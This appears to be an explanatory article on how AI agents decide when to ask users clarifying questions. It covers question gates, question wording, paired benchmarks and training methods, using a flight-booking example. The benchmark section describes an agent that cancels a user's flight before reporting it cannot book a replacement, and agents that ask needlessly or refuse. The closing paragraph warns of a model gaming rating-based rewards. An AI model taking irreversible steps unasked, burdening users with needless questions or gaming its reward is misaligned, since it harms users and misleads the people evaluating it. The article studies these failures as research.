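A travel assistant could easily make the same mistake. It can find both fares to Lisbon by itself, but the fares don't show which flight the traveller wants.

### Why a value-of-information gate failed

An assistant that could estimate the value of each question accurately wouldn't need a cap. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a gate adapted from the value-of-information rule. As in the original method, the model estimated how replies to a question would change the probability of each thing the customer might want. A question passed if the model expected it to raise the highest of these probabilities by more than about 0.27.

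The gate did worse than no limit. Attention cost was 30.7 with the gate and 29.5 with unlimited asking, on a scale where 100 stands for 15 units. The reward fell from 49.4 to 47.4, and the average value of the questions also fell.

One reason is that the gate stopped few questions. In a sample of its decisions with three GPT models, it approved 45% of draft questions, replaced 37% and rejected 18%. The typical estimate was 0.45, far above the threshold. The gate also did not screen confirmations and suggestions, which made up about a quarter of the optional requests when agents could ask freely. In the support tasks, if the gate still rejected a question after two revisions, the agent could ask it anyway.

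A stricter gate did not fix the problem. In a follow-up, the gate checked every optional request and could block it. With a threshold of 0.50, questions fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per conversation, but the reward was 4.2 points lower than with a simple cap that placed the same demand on the user's attention. In another test, the agent with the gate had the same caps as the other agents. It asked about as many questions as they did but chose worse ones, and its reward was 4.6 points lower for the same demand on attention.

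The gate was evidently bad at identifying which questions mattered. Among the questions it approved, its estimates did not correlate with the value ratings, probably because it measured only how much an answer would reduce uncertainty. The full rule also includes how much harm a wrong choice would do. If an agent is equally unsure why a customer is returning a coat and which size they want instead, this gate scores the two questions equally, although only the size affects the exchange.

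Like the original rule, the gate depended on accurate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues note that they tested their own adaptation, not the original method in its original setting. Their result is a reason not to base a gate on uncertainty alone. Before relying on a gate that includes the stakes, a developer should check its estimates against outcomes in real tasks, and keep a cap in place until then.

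### Writing the question

The readability rating covers five things. The user should see what the agent needs and why, have only one thing to answer, and not have to decode jargon. Any action the agent requests should be concrete, and the question should be as short as clarity allows.

This question for the traveller fails on most of them:

> What are your preferences for fare, connections and total journey time, and should I go ahead with accommodation?

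It contains four requests, so "yes" would be hard to interpret. "Connection tolerance" is jargon. There are no prices, and she can't tell what will happen if she ignores the message. A better version would be:

> Which flight to Lisbon should I book? Both land on 11 May, the day before your talk.
>
> - Direct: $790, lands at 8:00
> - Via Madrid: $520, lands at 17:00 after an eight-hour layover
>
> You can skip this question. If you do, or if I don't hear from you by six, I'll book the direct flight. You can cancel it for free until noon tomorrow.

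This question asks for one decision, and each option shows its consequences. Both descriptions give the price before the arrival time, so she can compare them quickly. They are also similar in length, so neither stands out.

The question includes the date of the talk because people check a result less carefully after answering questions about it. If the assistant has the wrong day, the user has a chance to notice before it books anything.

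The message should state the default so that she knows what will happen if she skips the question. The default should be the option the assistant would have chosen without asking. If she skips the question, the assistant shouldn't record a preference. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a stated default or a way to skip reduces the burden.

If the assistant groups several questions in one message, each should have its own options and default, so that the traveller can choose a flight and skip the hotel question. Capping only the number of messages encourages the agent to put more questions in each one. With one optional message allowed, 64% of messages contained more than one question, up from 53% without a cap. Developers should therefore also limit the number of questions per message.

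### Testing with paired cases

An assistant that always asks will do well on a test in which every task has something missing. A fairer test pairs each task in which the assistant should ask with a nearly identical one in which it should not. For the Lisbon trip, a tester could change only the fare for the flight via Madrid. If that flight costs $520 and the direct one $790, the assistant should ask. If the Madrid flight costs $780, it should book the direct one. Another pair could differ only in whether the traveller's messages show that she has always wanted to see Madrid.

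*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents abstain when they should. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. In the other, a single change to the request, the tools or the data makes it wrong to go ahead. The change might remove a necessary detail, make the request ambiguous, or add a record that contradicts the request. The agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Choosing at random whether to act can't score above 25%.

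Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models tested, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models passed fewer than half. The test predates GPT-6 Astra. Models that did better at ordinary tasks were not much better at holding back, so a more capable model won't necessarily hold back better.

This tests more than whether an agent asks. An agent can pass the second task in a pair by asking for clarification or by refusing, and some tasks involve broken tools or risks that no answer from the user would remove. The test also has no cases in which the user only has to choose between acceptable options, so a developer would have to write those.

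One failure especially relevant to booking is reporting a problem too late. A user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and only then reports the problem. The final message alone would look appropriately cautious, so Liu and colleagues also check the agent's actions. A test of clarifying questions should likewise check that the agent asked before taking any step the user can't undo.

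### Two rates instead of one score

An assistant can fail by asking when it should act or by acting when it should ask. A single accuracy score hides which of these it does. In this invented comparison, both assistants make the right choice 70% of the time in a paired test:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Under-asking: didn't ask when it should have | 20% | 50% |
| Over-asking: asked when it shouldn't have | 40% | 10% |
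| Loss per 100 tasks if half contain a fork | $170 | $200 |
| Loss per 100 tasks if one in ten contains a fork | $194 | $80 |

The losses use the earlier flight figures. A needless question costs $5. A missed fork has a net loss of $7, which is the expected loss of $12 minus the $5 saved by not asking. Assistant A is slightly better if half of all tasks contain a fork, but Assistant B is much better if only a tenth do. Higher stakes would favour Assistant A again. A paired test always has equal numbers of both cases, so developers should combine its two error rates with an estimate of how often forks occur in real use.

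*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines two related measures. Its tasks leave out information that the agent needs, and the agent discovers these gaps, called blockers, as it works. Recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that address a blocker. The Ask-F1 score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

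Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that resolves four of them by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision. Its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%. An agent that resolves the same four with five questions scores 80%. The harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. No model that the benchmark's developers tested did well on both measures.

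Ask-F1 doesn't account for stakes, so missing a blocker counts the same whether it would waste a minute or a week. Developers should also report precision and recall separately, because low precision and low recall need different fixes. In the online shopping tasks, for example, each customer held back about seven requirements. Agents learned only 31% of them even with unlimited questions, and 23% with a cap and memory-guided review. The reviewed questions were rated slightly more valuable, but those ratings don't cover the questions agents failed to ask.

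Models also ask too little in other tests. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) compared ten models in long conversations with six types of simulated user, some of whom gave vague or contradictory replies. The models tended to answer too early and did worse as conversations grew longer. ClarifyAgent, a system that split the decision to ask into separate steps, made better choices with all six types of user.

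Many older benchmarks check whether a model notices an ambiguity and writes a sensible question about it. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) argues for judging the model's whole policy for asking questions instead, including when it stops. Each question can look reasonable even when the model asks far too many.

### When asking makes the answer worse

A good question is useful only if the assistant uses the reply well. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models on ten sets of problems in mathematics, science, medicine and social reasoning. Simulated users had hidden preferences about how the model should explain the answer, such as how much jargon to use. Each model answered once knowing nothing about the user, once after a chance to ask up to five questions, and once with the full list of preferences.

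As in the test of Pep, a generic answer scores 0 and one written with the full list of preferences scores 100. The score after asking was below zero in 61 of 210 combinations of a model and a problem set. This is the source of the finding, in the abstract and later papers, that 29% of attempts to elicit preferences made the answers fit worse. But each of the 210 scores is an average over many conversations, so the share of single conversations in which asking did harm could be higher or lower.

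Some of the losses were large, with OpenAI's o3 scoring −50.4 on a set of logic problems, but six of the 61 were within one point of zero. Claude Opus 4 scored above zero on all ten sets. Even the best result, 40.3, was less than half the score of an answer written with full knowledge of the user.

Li, Bose and colleagues suggest that models over-correct, changing parts of an answer that were already fine. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, although those that asked more tended to produce better-fitting answers. But when models had to ask a fixed number of questions (two, four or eight), asking more improved the fit on social problems and reduced it on mathematics and science.

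Answers also became less accurate. The models got 65.2% of problems right with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences, and 60.1% after asking. Two thirds of the drop occurred without any questions, so it came mostly from trying to follow the preferences.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their users had preferences about explanations, not about money or time. Language models wrote the user profiles and graded the answers. Newer models may handle the replies better, but the experiment shows why a test needs a version of the assistant that asks nothing. Without that comparison, a developer could see good questions and informative replies and not realize that the results had become worse.

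### What simulated users leave out

Almost all these tests use a language model to simulate the user, and a small change in its instructions can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of simulated customer in part of their experiment. Under a one-question cap, memory-guided review raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers gave details only on request, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions, which made them more forthcoming. The caps reduced the demand on customers' attention in both versions.

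Nobody knows which version of the test user is closer to real customers, who vary in how much information they volunteer. A developer should test with at least one talkative user, one reticent user, and one who skips questions or changes their mind. An improvement that appears with only one of them may not hold for real customers.

Tests with simulated users also measure the benefit of an answer much better than the burden of giving it. After using simulation to choose a limit on the number of questions and a style for them, a developer should try both with a small group of people over several weeks. The developer should record which questions people skip, what they change later and whether they keep using the assistant. The developer should also put deliberate mistakes in some of the results, where they can't cause harm, to see whether people still notice errors after answering questions.

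### Training a model to ask

A developer can also train a model to choose better questions. One method is by Dou and Liu (2026), in *TO-GATE*, who have a model learn from its own best and worst conversations. First, GPT-4 writes an ideal answer to a task, with full knowledge of an invented user. The model in training doesn't see the user's profile. It holds ten conversations with a simulated user who does, and each conversation s gets a score:

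score(s) = log p(ideal answer | task, s)

This score measures how likely the original, untrained model is to produce the ideal answer after that conversation. Suppose a vegetarian user wants a pasta recipe. A conversation that reveals the user is vegetarian makes a meatless recipe much more likely than a conversation about the size of their saucepan does, so it scores higher.

The model first learns to imitate the best of the ten conversations. It then learns from the contrast between the best and the worst, with a technique called direct preference optimization. If q₁ stands for the questions in the best conversation and q₂ for those in the worst, training reduces this quantity:

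−log σ( β · log[π(q₁)/π₀(q₁)] − β · log[π(q₂)/π₀(q₂)] )

Here π is the probability the model now gives the questions, π₀ is the probability it gave them after the imitation step, and β controls the strength of the effect. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The quantity shrinks as the good questions become more likely and the bad ones less likely. A second term does the same for the final answers. The model then holds new conversations, and the process repeats for up to four rounds.

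An earlier method, STaR-GATE, trained only on the best conversations, so the model never learned what to avoid. Dou and Liu report an improvement of 9.32% on standard tests, which used simulated users and had GPT-4 as the judge.

This teaches a model which questions to ask, but not whether to ask. The score doesn't account for the user's effort, so a conversation with ten questions scores higher than one with two if it makes the ideal answer even slightly more likely. To learn when not to ask, a model needs a reward that falls when it asks unnecessary questions.

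*HiL-Bench* uses a version of its Ask-F1 score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks with missing information, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. A model with 32 billion parameters became better at recognising when it needed help. It may be important that this reward applies to the questions themselves. Bose and colleagues rewarded their model only for its final response, which did not show which questions had helped, and they think this is why it adapted so little to its users.

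A developer could combine these ideas by subtracting a penalty for taking up the user's attention from the score of each practice conversation, and by including one conversation with no questions among the ten. The model would then learn to act without asking whenever that gave the highest total. This combination is untested. A model trained on another model's ratings may learn to write questions that get high ratings but help no one, so the developer should keep the paired test cases out of the training.
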